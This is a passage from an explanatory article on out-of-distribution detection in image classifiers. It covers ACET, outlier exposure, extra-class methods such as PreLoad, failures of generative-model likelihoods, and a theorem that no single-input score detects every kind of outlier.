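| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

CEDA learned to recognise the noise, but a search nearby still found images that it classified with high confidence. ACET removed most of those as well. For the house numbers in SVHN, the share of images accepted at the usual 95% cut-off dropped from 78.3% to 14.6% with CEDA and 11.8% with ACET. For CIFAR-100, the share barely changed, from 71.5% to 72.0% with CEDA and 71.1% with ACET.

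Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on unfamiliar images that are structured like the training images. The same happened with a digit classifier, where ACET cut mean confidence from 65.4% to 23.9% on clothing but only from 82.1% to 75.2% on letters. Letters share strokes with digits, and training on blurred noise doesn't teach a network to tell letters from digits.

ACET doesn't remove the confident regions far from the training data either. On CIFAR-10, the researchers had to multiply a noise image by a median factor of 45.3 to reach 99.9% confidence, up from 8.1 without ACET. When they clipped the scaled images back into the valid range, ACET reduced the share with more than 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4%. The method therefore helped most on inputs that the network could actually receive.

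### Outlier exposure and an extra class

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, uses real images instead of noise. For each outlier, the training loss includes a term that is lowest when all the class probabilities are equal:

−(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ.

If a classifier with ten classes gives an outlier a 91% probability of being a "cat" and 1% for each other class, the loss is 4.15. The loss falls to its minimum of 2.30 when every class gets 10%.

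An alternative is to assign the outliers to an added "none of these" class. PreLoad, Rashid and colleagues' method, gives this class a logit that depends on the squares of the features, so that it wins far from the training data. The ordinary classes then have acceptance regions with an outer edge. Let uⱼ be the positive weight on the squared feature zⱼ², and b₀ the extra class's bias. Class i beats the extra class only if

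wᵢ·z + bᵢ > Σⱼ uⱼzⱼ² + b₀.

Completing the square turns this into

Σⱼ uⱼ (zⱼ − wᵢⱼ/(2uⱼ))² < bᵢ − b₀ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²/(4uⱼ),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of class i on feature j. The points that satisfy this lie inside an ellipsoid, much like the acceptance region of a Mahalanobis detector. Here, though, the network learns the ellipsoid from outliers as well as known examples.

The edge can lie far beyond the feature values that real images produce. If a classifier has one feature z, an ordinary logit of 5z and an extra logit of 0.01z² − 5, the ordinary class wins until z reaches about 501. If real images produce features around 10, the squared term has almost no effect on them. This may explain why PreLoad does no better than a linear extra class on ordinary images.

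Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 random images as outliers for every method that needs them. The table shows the FPR95 averaged over several image datasets and two kinds of noise in the normal range.

| Training set | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Linear extra class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6% | 31.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| SVHN | 23.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
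| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

Training on outliers helped in every case. Outlier exposure was only slightly ahead of DDU's Gaussians on Fashion-MNIST (31.7% against 35.1%) and CIFAR-100 (60.2% against 66.0%), and both differences are within the margin of error. The extra-class methods did best on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Rashid and colleagues point out that these methods score an input by the probability of the extra class, which is trained directly on outliers, while outlier exposure uses the highest probability among the known classes.

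The averages don't show how well the methods would handle an unfamiliar class unlike anything in the 300,000 outliers. Lee and Kang's leave-one-out test showed how much a detector's score can fall without examples from the dataset it has to reject.

PreLoad can also be added to a trained classifier with ten more passes through the data, but the results are weaker. Its FPR95 was then 12.0% on CIFAR-10 and 39.5% on CIFAR-100.

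Outlier exposure had an FPR95 of at least 99% on noise multiplied by 10,000 for every training set except MNIST, where it averaged 56.6%. A network can therefore give low confidence to all its training outliers and still give high confidence to inputs farther away.

### Why outliers near the boundary aren't enough

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed using a second network to generate outliers close to the known classes, which show exactly where each class should end, and training the classifier to give these outliers equal class probabilities. They hoped that low confidence around the classes would extend outwards. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) explains why it usually doesn't.

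Suppose a ReLU network takes a single number x as input and classifies it as cat or dog. At x = 3, where the cat training examples are, the cat logit is 5 higher than the dog logit. The network is also trained to give equal probabilities to an outlier at x = 5, so this gap must fall to zero there, by 2.5 per unit if it falls linearly. There are no training examples beyond x = 5. If no ReLU switches on or off in that region, the cat logit keeps falling relative to the dog logit at the same rate. At x = 7 the dog logit is 5 higher, and the network predicts "dog" with 99.3% confidence.

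For the network to stay uncertain beyond the outlier, both logits would have to change at the same rate from there on. With more input variables, at least two logits would have to tie for the fastest growth in every unbounded piece of the input space, and the loss on nearby outliers doesn't enforce this.

With an extra class, the same behaviour can help. The extra class's logit has to rise between x = 3 and x = 5 to overtake the cat logit. If the trend continues beyond x = 5, the gap between the two logits keeps growing.

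Vernekar and colleagues tested this with two round clusters centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They placed outliers just outside the clusters and tested the classifiers on a square from −50 to 50 on each axis. The classifier trained to give outliers equal class probabilities was highly confident at many distant points, while the one with an extra class rejected them. When the training outliers filled the whole square, both methods worked. The network that generated outliers was less successful because its outliers covered only parts of the clusters' boundaries, even in two dimensions.

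The researchers say they can't guarantee that the extra class will get the highest probability far from the training data, and Rashid and colleagues' results show that it may not. On SVHN, the linear extra class had an average FPR95 of 80% on the scaled noise over five runs, with an error margin of 20 points. Four complete failures and one complete success would give exactly those figures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the average was 20%, which is consistent with one failure in five. Small differences between training runs can apparently determine which class gets the highest probability far from the data.

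Filling the input space with outliers isn't practical for photographs, because a finite sample can't cover every kind of image. Any method that trains on outliers therefore depends on how well they represent the inputs the classifier will later receive.

### Modelling the images directly

A detector could avoid the classifier's features by estimating how likely an image is under the training distribution. Deep generative models do this, but some trained on CIFAR-10 have given images of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's own images. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that the models misestimate the likelihood of the house-number images, and that a tiny overall error is enough to cause this.

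Suppose there are a million possible known images, all equally likely, and 100 OOD images that should have zero probability. If a model spreads one ten-thousandth of the total probability evenly over the OOD images, each gets a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each known image. The model would generate an OOD image only once in 10,000 attempts, so it looks almost perfect as a generator, but using its likelihoods to measure familiarity would rank every OOD image above every known one.

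### No detector works for every kind of outlier

A perfect model of the training data wouldn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any score computed from a single input, there are OOD distributions on which it does no better than chance. The proof requires only that different inputs can get the same score, which is true of any practical score that reduces an image to one number.

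The proof constructs such a distribution:

1. Take a score and the distribution of its values on known inputs.
2. Among the inputs that share a score, make some more common and others less common, without changing how often that score occurs.
3. The result is a new distribution of inputs with exactly the same distribution of scores.
4. Any cut-off then rejects the same share of known and OOD inputs, so the AUROC is 50%.

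For example, suppose the known inputs are points in a plane that follow a standard Gaussian distribution centred at the origin. The score is their true density, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Suppose every point is then moved to the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the origin. The point (3, 1) moves to about (2.24, 2.24), and both are 3.16 units from the origin. Known inputs almost never fall on that line, but the density score can't distinguish the moved points from the originals.

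A detector that rejects points on the diagonal would be perfect here but useless against points along a different line. The density score couldn't detect those points either if they kept the same distances from the origin.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all possible OOD inputs, even for detectors whose acceptance regions are bounded, but it doesn't imply that a detector will fail on any particular set of photographs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores is useful only after researchers specify which OOD inputs they want to detect. For a tissue classifier, a detector that works on slides with a new stain may be no better than chance on slides of an unseen disease.
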